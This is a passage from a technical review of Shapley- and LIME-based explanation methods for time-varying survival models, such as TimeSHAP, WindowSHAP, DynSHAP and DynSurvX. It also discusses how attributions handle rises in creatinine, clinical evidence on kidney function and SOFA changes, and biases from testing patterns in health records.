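*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) applies Kernel SHAP to a recurrent network by altering the entire input sequence. Altering only the latest measurements and leaving the hidden state unchanged would omit all influence of earlier visits from the explanation. *TimeSHAP* treats the sequence as a grid with a row for each covariate and a column for each event. It hides a covariate by replacing its whole row with that covariate's average in the training data, and hides an event by replacing its whole column with the covariates' averages. It can also score single cells, meaning one covariate at one event.

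Long sequences have too many cells to score individually, so TimeSHAP merges old events. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, then moves the split back from near the end until the older part's total contribution falls below a set threshold. It then treats the older part as one player. For cells, it first finds the most important rows and columns, then scores each cell where they cross separately and puts the others into groups.

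Bento and colleagues used TimeSHAP on a network that detects bank account takeovers. In sequences that the network flagged, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average, and merging older events left only about a tenth of the sequence to explain in detail. The explanations also gave a lot of weight to the client's age. This led to an audit, which confirmed with separate evidence that the network was at fault, because it raised more false alarms for older clients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to intensive care records by explaining the prediction at every time step, not only the last.

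Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP*, object that the oldest events are not always the least important. A head injury at the start of a hospital stay may matter throughout. They divide each covariate's series into time windows, make each window a player, and share its Shapley value equally among the time points inside:

$$\phi_{(i,t)}=\frac{\phi_{\omega}}{|\omega|}\quad\text{for every time point } t \text{ in window } \omega \text{ of covariate } i.$$

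If a ten-hour window of blood pressure contributes 5 points, each hour gets 0.5, even if one crisis at hour 7 accounted for all 5. Merging hours into windows makes the calculation manageable. With 120 hourly time steps, merging ten at a time cut computing time by 80% compared with Kernel SHAP.

WindowSHAP can use fixed windows, a window that slides along the series, or dynamic windows. The dynamic version starts with the whole series and repeatedly halves any window whose attribution exceeds a threshold, so the windows are shorter where the attribution is large. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), Serramazza, Papadeas and colleagues tested eight ways of dividing a series into segments, with four classifiers.

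TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP weren't built for survival models, but both can explain any output that is a single number, such as predicted survival at two years. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2025) developed *JointLIME* for survival analysis in credit scoring. According to Nguyen and Guilloux, it approximates the black-box predictions near one case with a joint model, which links a variable's smooth trajectory to the hazard. The approximation can show how strongly the whole trajectory relates to predicted risk, but it doesn't divide the effect among time periods.

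### DynSHAP

*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) combines both time axes. It divides the patient's history into $K$ bins of equal width and averages all measurements of a covariate that fall into the same bin. With $M$ covariates, each of the $K\times M$ pairs of bin and covariate is a player. As in SurvSHAP(t), every horizon gets its own set of attributions. The method can show, for example, that albumin in the third year lowered predicted survival at year eight by 4 points.

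Averaging the results in a bin discards their order. A bin in which bilirubin rises from 1 to 3 gets the same value, 2, as one in which it falls from 3 to 1. Anokhina and colleagues used a bin width of 1 in all experiments and left the effect of other widths to future work. Their method also gives zero to any pair without a measurement. If a network has learned that a missing test is a good sign, because doctors saw no need for it, the chart will not show this.

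The marginal version fills hidden pairs with other patients' values at the corresponding visits. The conditional version, Temporal DynSHAP, draws them from linear regressions on the previous bin:

$$x_f^{(t)}=\mathbf w_{t,f}^{\top}\mathbf x^{(t-1)}+b_{t,f}+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{t,f}^2).$$

This only roughly approximates the full conditional distribution. The regression estimates a hidden value in year 3 from year 2 but not from year 4, even when the year 4 result is known. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it can also produce values such as 0.4, although the true value is always 0 or 1.

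To test both versions, Anokhina and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients with irregular visits and a known hazard,

$$h(t)=\lambda\gamma t^{\gamma-1}\exp\{2.5\,F_0(t)-2.5\,F_1(t)+0.5\,F_2\}.$$

$F_0$ is a biomarker whose successive values are strongly correlated, $F_1$ is a treatment that starts at a different time in each treated patient, $F_2$ is a fixed risk factor, and a fourth covariate is noise. DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit were trained on these data, and each explanation was compared with reference values.

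The reference values are not the coefficients in the hazard. They are Shapley values of the trained network, which the researchers calculated with conditional replacement from the true distributions behind the simulation. This is a sensible choice, because an explanation should match the network even where the network is wrong about the patients. It does favour the conditional version, since the marginal one aims at a different quantity. The table gives the root mean squared error, so lower is better:

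| | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP (conditional) | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Kernel DynSHAP (marginal) | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Sampling DynSHAP (marginal) | 0.0065 | 0.0134 |
| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |
| Landmark SHAP | 0.0269 | 0.0322 |

The conditional version halved the error on DySurv but doubled it on Dynamic-DeepHit, where this version did slightly worse than random noise. Landmark SHAP, which explains a separate prediction at each chosen time without the accumulated history, did worst on both networks.

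The comparison with noise changes a little under the mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes. On Dynamic-DeepHit, the conditional version had an error of 0.0131, against 0.0195 for noise and 0.0057 for the marginal version. So most of the conditional version's attributions were better than noise, but some were far off. The marginal version also compares better with noise on DySurv by this measure, with an error of 0.0019 against 0.0061.

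Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may have failed to learn the linear correlations in the data. That explanation seems insufficient, because the reference values and the conditional version run the same network and differ only in how they draw the hidden values. Perhaps Dynamic-DeepHit is highly sensitive to small differences between the fitted regressions and the true distribution. Nobody has tested either idea, and with results from only one simulated dataset and two networks, an analyst can't predict which version will do better on a third network.

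A simpler check used a linear model with independent inputs, for which the exact Shapley value is $\beta_{t,i}(x_{t,i}-\mathbb E[X_{t,i}])$, whichever replacement one uses. The marginal versions had errors below $10^{-13}$, while the conditional version had an error of 0.05, probably because its regressions found chance correlations among unrelated inputs. The conditional version ran faster, but it was less stable on the simulated and liver data when the researchers added a little noise to the patients' measurements.

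### Deleting the most important measurements

With real patients there are no reference values, so Anokhina and colleagues used a deletion test. They grouped correlated pairs of bin and covariate, ranked the groups by total attribution, and replaced them with other patients' values, the most important groups first. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should change a lot. They compared the average change with that from deleting groups in random order:

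| Data and network | Marginal (Kernel) | Conditional | Landmark SHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease, DySurv | 0.0262 | 0.0247 | 0.0213 | 0.0151 |
| Liver disease, Dynamic-DeepHit | 0.0674 | 0.0674 | 0.0578 | 0.0378 |
| Multiple sclerosis, DySurv | 0.0094 | 0.0079 | 0.0068 | 0.0097 |
| Multiple sclerosis, Dynamic-DeepHit | 0.0034 | 0.0039 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 |
| Simulation, DySurv | 0.0213 | 0.0213 | 0.0206 | 0.0104 |
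| Simulation, Dynamic-DeepHit | 0.0357 | 0.0289 | 0.0326 | 0.0219 |

On the liver data, which come from a trial with 312 patients and 18 covariates, both versions clearly beat random deletion. On the multiple sclerosis data, no method did better than chance for DySurv, and the advantage was small for Dynamic-DeepHit. That dataset has 500 artificial patients sampled from real records, and most of its 98 covariates record whether a patient received a particular diagnosis or drug. Anokhina and colleagues attribute the poor results to sparse data.

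The networks' poor predictions may be part of the problem. On the multiple sclerosis data, their integrated Brier scores were 0.31 and 0.34, worse than the 0.25 scored by a model that always predicts a 50% chance of survival. The networks ranked patients reasonably well, with C-indices of 0.78 and 0.77, but the attributions divide up the predicted probabilities, which were inaccurate. An explanation could still describe such a network correctly, but it would be of little use to a clinician.

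The test can't show which replacement is better, because it fills deleted cells with other patients' values, as the marginal version does, and so favours that version, just as the simulation favoured the conditional one. A method can also do fairly well on the test by putting the groups in roughly the right order, even if it gets the size and timing of the attributions wrong. Landmark SHAP had the largest errors in the simulation, yet it came close to the other methods here and beat the conditional version in the last row.

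### All the weight on the last visit

In the data from liver patients, the choice of replacement values also strongly affected which time points appeared important. Both versions of DynSHAP identified albumin, bilirubin and signs of fluid retention as important, and doctors have long used these to assess the disease. But for Dynamic-DeepHit, the marginal version assigned nearly all the importance to the last time point, while the conditional version assigned more to earlier ones.

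Anokhina and colleagues warn that marginal replacement may miss how a model uses history. That could be happening here, but a network that mainly uses the latest values would probably produce the same result. Dynamic-DeepHit may well be such a network, because it has a direct path for the last visit. Conditional replacement would assign importance to earlier visits even if the network ignored them, as it did with last month's bilirubin in the invented example. Its wider spread of importance across visits therefore does not prove that Dynamic-DeepHit uses a patient's history.

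An analyst can test this directly by keeping the last visit fixed, replacing the earlier visits with those of a patient whose last visit was similar, and measuring how much the prediction changes. If it barely changes for most patients, the marginal chart is accurate for this network, but if it changes a lot, the chart leaves out some effect of the earlier visits.

### DynSurvX

DynSHAP scores every bin of every covariate, which takes a lot of computation when a hospital wants a new explanation after each visit. Nguyen and Guilloux's DynSurvX first selects which covariates to examine in more detail.

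The first phase treats each covariate's whole series as one player, and fixed covariates such as age are also players. Kernel SHAP estimates the players' Shapley values, and the method converts these into shares, $|\phi_\ell|/\sum_j|\phi_j|$. Analysts sort each patient's shares from largest to smallest, average the sorted lists over patients, and set the cut-off at the first big drop. Only series with shares above the cut-off go on to the second phase.

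The second phase divides each remaining series into windows, as dynamic WindowSHAP does, but adjusts the threshold as the number of windows grows. With $T$ windows, it splits any window whose share is at least $\min(\xi,1/T)$, where $\xi$ is a setting. Suppose $\xi=0.4$ and a patient has eight bilirubin tests. The method first splits the series into tests 1–4 and 5–8. If their shares are 20% and 80%, only the second window exceeds the 40% threshold, so it is split into tests 5–6 and 7–8. With three windows, the threshold falls to 33%. If the shares are now 20%, 25% and 55%, only the last window is split again. The final chart has one bar for tests 1–4, one for tests 5–6, and one each for tests 7 and 8.

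Screening can discard a covariate that matters. If a network adds 6 points of risk for a high early bilirubin and subtracts 6 for a high recent one, replacing the whole series at once does not change the predicted risk. Bilirubin then gets a share of zero and is excluded from the second phase. Nguyen and Guilloux recognise that a strong local effect can disappear this way. They varied the cut-off for Dynamic-DeepHit on the liver data and found much the same pattern each time. That is reassuring for those data, but a lower cut-off would still exclude a covariate whose effects cancel completely.

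The second phase also measures something narrower than the first, because the published formula hides all other covariates while it divides one covariate's effect among its time windows. In the bilirubin and albumin example, bilirubin alone raised the risk from 10% to 22%, so its windows would share 12 percentage points, although its Shapley value was 18. Charts of percentages don't show this difference. They also don't show the direction of each effect, because the shares use absolute values.

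### What the simulated process can confirm

Nguyen and Guilloux simulated 1,000 patients with three fixed covariates and five time series, each measured about 57 times on average. The series feed into a hidden risk process, and the event happens when this process first crosses a threshold. Only two of the five series affect the process, and one has five times the weight of the other. They derived importance scores for each series and period from the equations of the process and compared these scores with DynSurvX explanations of three models.

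DynSurvX's explanations came closest to the equations for CoxSig, a Cox-type model that summarises the shape of each patient's measurement paths. For Dynamic-DeepHit, DynSurvX found the most influential series but emphasised recent values more than the equations do. For DySurv, it spread importance over many covariates. CoxSig also predicted best on these data.

These reference scores describe the simulated process, not the fitted model, and Nguyen and Guilloux say that they are "not directly equivalent" to the attributions. If Dynamic-DeepHit relies on recent values, a faithful explanation of it must differ from the reference scores. A good match is encouraging when the model is accurate, but Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that a poor match could result from errors in either the model or DynSurvX. The reference scores also depend on the weights in the equations and leave out the patient's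 measured values, whereas a Shapley value grows as a measurement moves away from the average. DynSHAP's simulation avoids both problems by taking its reference values from the trained network.

In the same simulation, DynSurvX came closer to the theoretical scores than its competitors. JointLIME missed several influential covariates, and WindowSHAP found the main series but was less accurate about when they had influence. DynSurvX also needed 41–80% less computation than WindowSHAP across three datasets. Because of memory limits, the researchers ran WindowSHAP with only 50 subsets of inputs per explanation. In a separate check, 100 subsets gave similar results and 25 gave noticeably worse ones, so the limit probably didn't change which method did best.

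For the liver disease data, Nguyen and Guilloux used five blood tests, age and oedema (swelling caused by fluid), with six or seven visits per patient on average. They explained predictions for 150 patients. Bilirubin had the most influence on Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions, followed by albumin and the time blood takes to clot, and recent results mattered most. DySurv relied on clotting time and bilirubin but also on age and oedema. CoxSig relied mainly on age and predicted much less well than the other two. All three explanations concern the same disease and largely the same patients, so a doctor who reads one of them learns only how that model uses the measurements.

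DynSurvX and the marginal version of DynSHAP both indicate that Dynamic-DeepHit relies more on recent values in these patients. But DynSurvX also uses marginal replacement in practice, so any distortion from unrealistic series would affect both methods, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Nguyen and Guilloux name conditional replacement as a next step.

### Choosing a method

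The methods differ most in what receives an attribution, and each is blind to something as a result:

| Method | What receives an attribution | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SurvLIME | Each fixed covariate | Measurement times; effects that vary with the horizon |
| SurvSHAP(t), GradSHAP(t) | Each fixed covariate at each horizon | Measurement times |
| TimeSHAP | Covariates, events and selected cells | Detail in the older events that it merges |
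| WindowSHAP | Each covariate in each window | Differences within a window |
| JointLIME | Each covariate's whole trajectory | When the trajectory mattered |
| DynSHAP | Each covariate in each bin, at each horizon | Order within a bin; tests that nobody ordered |
| DynSurvX | Whole series, then windows of the leading ones | Direction of effects; series that fail the screening |

For a registry with yearly visits and a dozen covariates, DynSHAP is feasible and keeps the attributions for different prediction horizons separate. Hourly intensive care data have too many cells for DynSHAP, so DynSurvX or WindowSHAP will be more practical. DynSurvX is most suitable when many explanations are needed quickly and a few series drive the predictions. If the effects of early and late values may cancel out, WindowSHAP with fixed windows is safer because it doesn't drop any series beforehand. Integrated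 gradients are also worth running on a neural network because they did well in the benchmark by Fan and colleagues.

The choice of replacement should depend on the purpose of the analysis. A developer who wants to know whether a network relies on a suspicious code needs marginal replacement, because conditional replacement can give credit to an unused input that happens to correlate with a used one. Conditional replacement better suits a clinician who wants to know which results in the record carried the information behind a forecast. Its reliability depends on the model that fills in the values, so the analyst should hide some real measurements and check how well that model recovers them. Running both versions takes little work by comparison. The choice matters less where their results agree, but if they differ, the analyst should note on the chart which version produced it.

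Any of these methods can also assign attributions to the missingness mask and the gaps between visits, if the analyst enters them as separate covariates. If they stay fixed while the values change, the network may receive a normal bilirubin from another patient alongside this patient's record of six tests in two weeks. The attribution to bilirubin then describes the effect of its value in someone whose doctors were already worried.

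## Why importance scores do not show the effect of a change

None of the attribution methods above assigns importance to a rise or fall in a feature's value. A model small enough to work through by hand shows what a reader misses as a result.

### One model, two correct explanations

Suppose a model calculates a patient's log-risk from today's creatinine $c$ and the previous result $p$, both in mg/dL:

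$$g=0.5\,c+1.0\,(c-p)=1.5\,c-1.0\,p.$$

The two expressions are the same function. One is written in terms of the current level and the change since the last test, the other in terms of the two measurements. The average creatinine is 1.5 at both visits, so the average change is zero. For a linear model, the Shapley value with marginal replacement is simply the coefficient times the input's distance from its average. Patient A's creatinine has risen from 1.0 to 2.0, and patient B's has fallen from 3.0 to 2.0:

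| | Patient A (1.0 → 2.0) | Patient B (3.0 → 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Explained by measurement** | | |
| Current value | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Previous value | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| **Explained by level and change** | | |
| Current level | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Change | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| **Total, either way** | +1.25 | −0.75 |

Compared with a patient whose values are average, A's hazard is about 3.5 times as high and B's is about half as high. Both explanations are correct and add up to exactly these totals, but only the second shows that the model predicts a higher risk after a rise and a lower risk after a fall. In the first, today's result has the same bar for both patients. A doctor looking at A's chart would see that a normal earlier creatinine of 1.0 raised the risk, and might conclude that the model is broken. That bar is positive because a lower starting point means a bigger rise to today's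 2.0.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, work out the general form of this for integrated gradients. Let $T$ be any invertible and differentiable way of rewriting the input, with $z=T(x)$. Feeding $z$ through the inverse of $T$ and then through the model $f$ gives the same prediction as before, so an analyst can attribute the prediction to the new coordinates without retraining anything:

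$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z)=(z_i-\hat z_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial (f\circ T^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\,ds,$$

where $\hat z$ is the rewritten baseline and the integral runs along the straight line from $\hat z$ to $z$. In the creatinine model, raising the level while keeping the change fixed means raising both measurements, which gives $1.5-1.0=0.5$. Raising the change while keeping the current level fixed means lowering the previous value, which gives $+1.0$. These are the two coefficients behind the second explanation.

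Kechris and colleagues built a small classifier by hand to tell slow oscillations of about 1 Hz from faster ones of about 4 Hz, using one filter for each. Attributions to time points highlighted regularly spaced parts of the signal and explained very little. Attributions to frequencies identified the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component, which is what the classifier uses. They conclude that choosing the coordinates, such as time or frequency, is part of the explanation task. They worked on heart rate from wearable sensors, seizure detection and forecasting, so nobody has yet shown how well this works on a survival model.

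"The effect of the rise" is also ambiguous unless we specify which level is held fixed, today's or the previous one. The same model can be written as $0.5\,p+1.5\,(c-p)$, with the previous value as the level. Patient A then gets −0.25 for the level and +1.50 for the change, which again add up to 1.25. The coefficient of 1.0 is the difference in prediction between two people with the same creatinine today, one of whom had a value 1.0 lower last time. We need this coefficient to judge whether today's 2.0 is worse for being new. The coefficient of 1.5 is the difference between two people who started from the same value, one of whom is now 1.0 higher, so we use it to work out how the prediction will move if creatinine goes up by 1.0 before the next test.

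### How much the form of the inputs matters in practice

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested a cruder kind of rewriting on models that predict income and health insurance from American survey data. They kept the trained classifier fixed and grouped age into intervals before computing Shapley values. For one person, grouping age into 12 equal intervals moved it from the most important covariate to the fifth. Age moved by up to 20 places in some cases. Merging racial categories could bring the importance of race close to zero. They worry that a lender could use this to hide discrimination, since grouping ages looks like routine data preparation.

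In a follow-up, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found that rankings were more stable. Patel used a fixed random forest trained on census data, grouped age into 3, 5 or 10 intervals, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. Patel first measured how much Kernel SHAP's attributions vary between runs when nothing has changed. Depending on the grouping, the age attribution changed by more than nearly all of this random variation for 45% to 94% of people, with no change in the predicted class. Yet the order of the covariates hardly changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979 and typically the same top three. Changes in LIME's age attributions exceeded its own random variation in only two of the six groupings, mainly because LIME's attributions varied so much between runs.

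Patel also proves that, for Kernel SHAP, grouping the ages is the same as explaining the original model after slightly changing the ages of the person and of the people they are compared with. Part of the effect in both studies therefore comes from giving the model altered data. The creatinine example avoids this problem because the rewriting loses no information and every prediction stays the same. But neither study rewrote measurements as levels and changes, so we don't know how often this would change the importance ranking of the covariates in a real survival model.

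### What summaries remove

Rankings for a cohort often average the absolute size of each patient's attributions, as Anokhina and colleagues did in their chart for 62 liver patients. For patients A and B, the averages are 0.75 for the current creatinine and 1.00 for the previous one. The model uses the difference between the two results, but a reader would probably conclude from these averages that it relies more on old results than new ones.

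If the inputs are expressed as level and change, their averages are 0.25 and 1.00. The change then correctly ranks first, but the ranking no longer shows that a rise and a fall work in opposite directions. Keeping the signs doesn't help, because A's +1.00 and B's −1.00 average to zero. Plotting each patient's attribution against the measured value is more informative. In this model, the points for current creatinine lie on a line that slopes up, and those for previous creatinine lie on a line that slopes down. This pattern is a good sign that a model responds to rises.

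Treating the whole series as one input removes even more information about change. A then gets +1.25 for "creatinine" and B gets −0.75. A third patient, with long-standing kidney disease, had a creatinine of 4.0 at both visits. His log-risk is $1.5\times4.0-4.0=2.0$, compared with 0.75 for average values, so his creatinine also gets +1.25. He and A have the same score, although A's kidneys may be failing this week and his have been stable at a poor level. The first phase of DynSurvX has this limitation, and the time windows in its second phase bring back the problem of explaining by measurement.

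Marginal replacement can also put rises into a record that never had any. Suppose a different network calculates $0.5\,c$ plus 1.0 for every mg/dL of rise, and ignores falls. The analyst explains its prediction for the patient with stable kidney disease by filling in hidden values from people whose creatinine was 1.0 at both visits:

| Source of the values | Previous → current | Log-risk |
|---|---|---|
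| Both from another person | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Only the current value from the patient | 1.0 → 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Only the previous value from the patient | 4.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both from the patient | 4.0 → 4.0 | 2.0 |

The current value gets +3.0 and the previous value gets −1.5, averaged over both orders of revealing the inputs. These numbers are large because the network's input in the second row contains a rise of 3.0 mg/dL that the patient never had. Explaining the same output by the current level and the change gives +1.5 to the level and zero to the change, which describes the patient far better.

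Conditional replacement avoids the false rise in creatinine. If it fills in about 4.0 for a hidden value whenever the other measurement is 4.0, each measurement gets an importance score of +0.75. That chart is less alarming, but it still has no bar for change, so the reader has to look at the values to see that the creatinine was stable.

### Non-linear networks have no single effect of a rise

In the linear model, a rise of 1.0 adds 1.0 to the log-risk of any two patients with the same current level, however high that level is and however long the rise took. For a network that receives the current value $c$, the previous value $p$ and the time gap $\delta$, the corresponding quantity is

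$$D(c,d,\delta)=g(c,\,c-d,\,\delta)-g(c,\,c,\,\delta),$$

the difference between arriving at $c$ after a change of $d$ and having been at $c$ all along. Nothing forces this to be a constant times $d$. Suppose a network has learned to add the relative rise per day to the log-risk, up to a maximum of 1.5:

| Creatinine | Time between tests | Added log-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 → 2.0 | 1 day | 1.00 |
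| 3.0 → 4.0 | 1 day | 0.33 |
| 1.0 → 2.0 | 4 days | 0.25 |
| 1.0 → 3.0 | 1 day | 1.50 |

A rise of 1.0 mg/dL adds between 0.25 and 1.00 in these rows, and doubling the fast rise increases its contribution by only 50%. Any single figure for "the effect of rising creatinine" would be an average that depends on who is in the cohort and how often they had blood tests. If the time gap is a separate input, Shapley values also divide the effect of a fast rise among the two measurements and the gap, so the reader would have to add parts of three bars to find it.

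The sign of an attribution can also mislead. Suppose the predicted risk is 10% at a creatinine of 1.0, rises to 40% at 3.0 and falls to 30% at 4.0, perhaps because many patients at that level already receive dialysis. A patient at 3.5 has a predicted risk of 35%. With a baseline of 1.0, creatinine's attribution is +25 percentage points, yet a further increase to 4.0 would lower the prediction. The attribution reflects the overall change in predicted risk between 1.0 and 3.5, while the effect of a further increase depends on how the prediction changes above 3.5.

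Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects a broad class of methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. The attributions from these methods add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and the methods treat each input separately when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input. If the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, then for any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, it contains two models that behave in these ways near the patient and have exactly the same attributions. Therefore, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing which behaviour the model has.

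This is a worst-case result, and the scores may be much more reliable for a particular trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. Linear models are an exception, so in the table for patients A and B, dividing each attribution by the value's distance from average recovers the model's coefficients, 1.5 and −1.0.

They advise defining the question and then running the model many times. To find out whether a network responds to creatinine rising or falling, an analyst can fix today's value at 2.0 and vary the previous one from 1.0 to 3.0. In the linear model, the log-risk falls steadily from 2.0 to 0. In a non-linear network, the curve may bend and will probably differ between patients and time gaps, but it still shows how the predicted risk depends on the direction of change.

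### Whether change matters in patients

This effort is worthwhile only if a change in a measurement adds information about patients that the current level lacks. Zeng and colleagues give the obvious example, acute kidney injury, which is a sudden loss of kidney function. Under the criteria that doctors have used since 2012, the diagnosis requires a rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times the baseline within seven days, so a single value of 2.0 mg/dL doesn't show whether a patient has it.

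KDIGO, the organisation behind the international kidney guidelines, is revising its criteria for acute kidney injury. Its *Acute kidney injury* page describes a 2026 draft that adds markers of structural damage to the functional criteria. Timing and comparison with an earlier value remain essential, because under the wording released for comment the abnormality must have arisen within up to seven days, and doctors should establish a baseline creatinine for every patient with a suspected or confirmed injury.

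The best way to measure a rise in creatinine depends on the starting level. If creatinine climbs by 0.5 a day, a patient who starts at 1.0 reaches 1.5 times the baseline after one day, but a patient who starts at 3.0 takes three days. Libório, Macedo and colleagues (2013), in *Kidney Disease Improving Global Outcomes or creatinine kinetics criteria*, recount that similar calculations showed that percentage criteria can delay the diagnosis in people with chronic kidney disease, and led to a proposal to use absolute rises over set periods instead.

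There is strong evidence that a change in kidney function predicts kidney failure, which a definition alone does not establish. Researchers often measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which falls as creatinine rises. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate decline and risk of end-stage renal disease* reports that, among people with type 2 diabetes, a 20% fall in eGFR over two years was associated with 3.9 times the risk of later kidney failure compared with no change. The ratio was 8.2 for a 30% fall and 22.9 for a 53% fall. Some of the increased risk may reflect the lower eGFR that these patients had reached by the end of the two years.

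In other cohorts, the relation between eGFR change and outcome can be irregular. In a Japanese study, *Importance of glomerular filtration rate change as surrogate endpoint*, larger falls over two or three years tended to go with a higher risk of kidney failure, but changes over one year did not, and neither did the fitted slope. Among people whose eGFR was already low, increases also went with high risk. The review *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* describes a study in which mortality was highest in people whose eGFR rose or fell by at least 5 units a year. Muscle produces creatinine, so kidney function can appear to improve in a patient who is losing muscle, which may explain the high mortality among people whose eGFR rose. A network that had learned such a pattern would predict higher risk for both rises and falls, which a single signed score could not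 describe.

In intensive care, much of the evidence concerns the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a total scale of 0 to 24. Ferreira and colleagues followed 352 patients in a Belgian unit (*Serial evaluation of the SOFA score to predict outcome*, 2001). The mean and highest scores during the stay correlated most strongly with death, followed by changes in the score and then the score on admission. Zeng and colleagues cite this result to help explain why their model's latent states tracked the severity of illness more closely than its trend, although they had trained the states to reflect both.

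Larger and newer data show the same pattern. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,076 patients in Stockholm and found that, on every day examined, that day's score predicted death within 30 days better than the change since day 1. On day 2, a score of at least 8 identified 77% of the patients who died, while a rise of at least 2 points identified only 34%, though the rise also gave somewhat fewer false alarms. *Evaluation of SOFA-based models for predicting mortality in the ICU*, a systematic review, lists a study in which a score built from each organ's worst value had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.635 for its increase since admission. *Relationship between ΔSOFA and mortality* found an AUROC of 0.914 for the change, but this figure is very uncertain because the study had only 80 patients, about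 13 of whom died.

These comparisons do not show that change is unimportant. The highest score already includes any deterioration, since it equals the first score plus the largest rise above it. It is also unknown until the stay is over, so a model that makes predictions on day 2 can't use it. The comparisons also test change alone against level alone, and change alone is bound to do badly because a rise of 2 points means something different at a score of 2 than at 12.

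Studies that measure change directly find large differences in mortality. *Describing organ dysfunction in the intensive care unit*, a study of 20,000 patients, found that 40.3% of those whose score rose by at least 2 points from admission died in hospital, compared with 17.5% of the others. Ferreira and colleagues found that at least half of the patients whose score rose during the first 48 hours died, whatever their initial score. Among patients who started at 11 or below, fewer than 6% died if the score fell in that time. If it stayed the same or rose, 37% of those who started between 2 and 7 died, as did 60% of those who started between 8 and 11. Among patients who started above 11, more than 90% died.

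These figures still don't isolate the effect of change, for the same reason that the creatinine model had two coefficients for a rise. Of two patients who both started at 6, the one whose score rose also has the higher score now. Even if only the current score mattered, so that $g=0.5\,c$, the model would equal $0.5\,p+0.5\,(c-p)$, and change would seem to matter among patients with the same starting score. To separate the effect of change from that of the current score, researchers would have to compare patients who have the same score now, some after a rise and others after a fall. None of the SOFA results above do this. The direction of change may well matter in intensive care, but an explanation that gives it little weight isn't necessarily wrong.

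### How far better inputs can help

Defenders of attribution methods can fairly reply that these methods are meant to describe the model, and that they described it correctly for patients A and B. Anyone who wants to know about rises can express the inputs in variables that include them.

The reply works if the new coordinates take the place of the old ones. A series of five creatinine results is equivalent to the latest result plus four successive differences, and an analyst can explain an existing network in those terms. Developers often do something else, which is to add the slope as an extra input and train the model again. The model then receives $c$, $p$ and $c-p$, and can express the same predictions in endlessly many ways:

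$$g=(1.5-k)\,c-(1-k)\,p+k\,(c-p)\quad\text{for any }k.$$

For patient A, the slope gets an attribution of $k$. With $k=0$ the slope appears on the chart to have no influence, and with $k=1$ it gets most of the attribution. Training with a light penalty on squared coefficients, which is common, would give a $k$ of about 0.83. The patient's predicted risk is the same in every case, so the size of the slope's bar depends on a detail of the training. Marginal replacement causes a further problem because it can combine a patient's rising results with another patient's negative slope.

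Differences also contain any errors introduced when developers fill in missing values. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 1.0 on Monday and 2.0 on Thursday, with no tests in between. On a daily grid that carries the last value forward, the series reads 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 2.0. An explanation by differences would show no change for two days and then a jump of 1.0 in one day. This is faithful to the model, because the network did receive that jump. But if the patient's kidneys had been getting steadily worse since Monday, a doctor who read the explanation as the patient's history would think the decline was three times as fast as it was.

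## When the model has learned how care is given

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a network can mislead a doctor about the disease, because the network learned from records of care. Clinicians decide which tests to order and which treatments to give, and the record often ends when they discharge the patient. These decisions depend on how ill the patient seems, so a network can use them to predict death. A doctor reading the explanation may then mistake the hospital's habits for features of the illness.

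### Tests that doctors order when they are worried

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well having a laboratory test predicts survival, without using the test's result. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and checked who was alive three years later. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of 272 common tests. Survival was lower among tested patients for 211 of these tests and higher for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

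They then compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these tests (68%), including creatinine, urea and bilirubin. The result was the better predictor for albumin.

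White blood cell counts show how this can happen. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high one. Doctors seldom test anyone at 4 am unless they are worried. Similarly, only 78.9% survived when a normal count came less than a day after the previous one, while more than 95% survived when an abnormal count came at least a year after.

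Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, each with one type of test, and didn't model the time of death. A network that also receives diagnoses and dozens of other results would probably gain less from timing, since its inputs already include some of the doctor's reasons for ordering a test. But the gain can still be substantial. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on 39 routine blood tests from 3,905 cancer patients to predict which complications would appear within two years. Its AUROC averaged 0.734. A model that received only the number of tests and the length of time they covered reached 0.649, well over half of the way from chance (0.5) to the full model.

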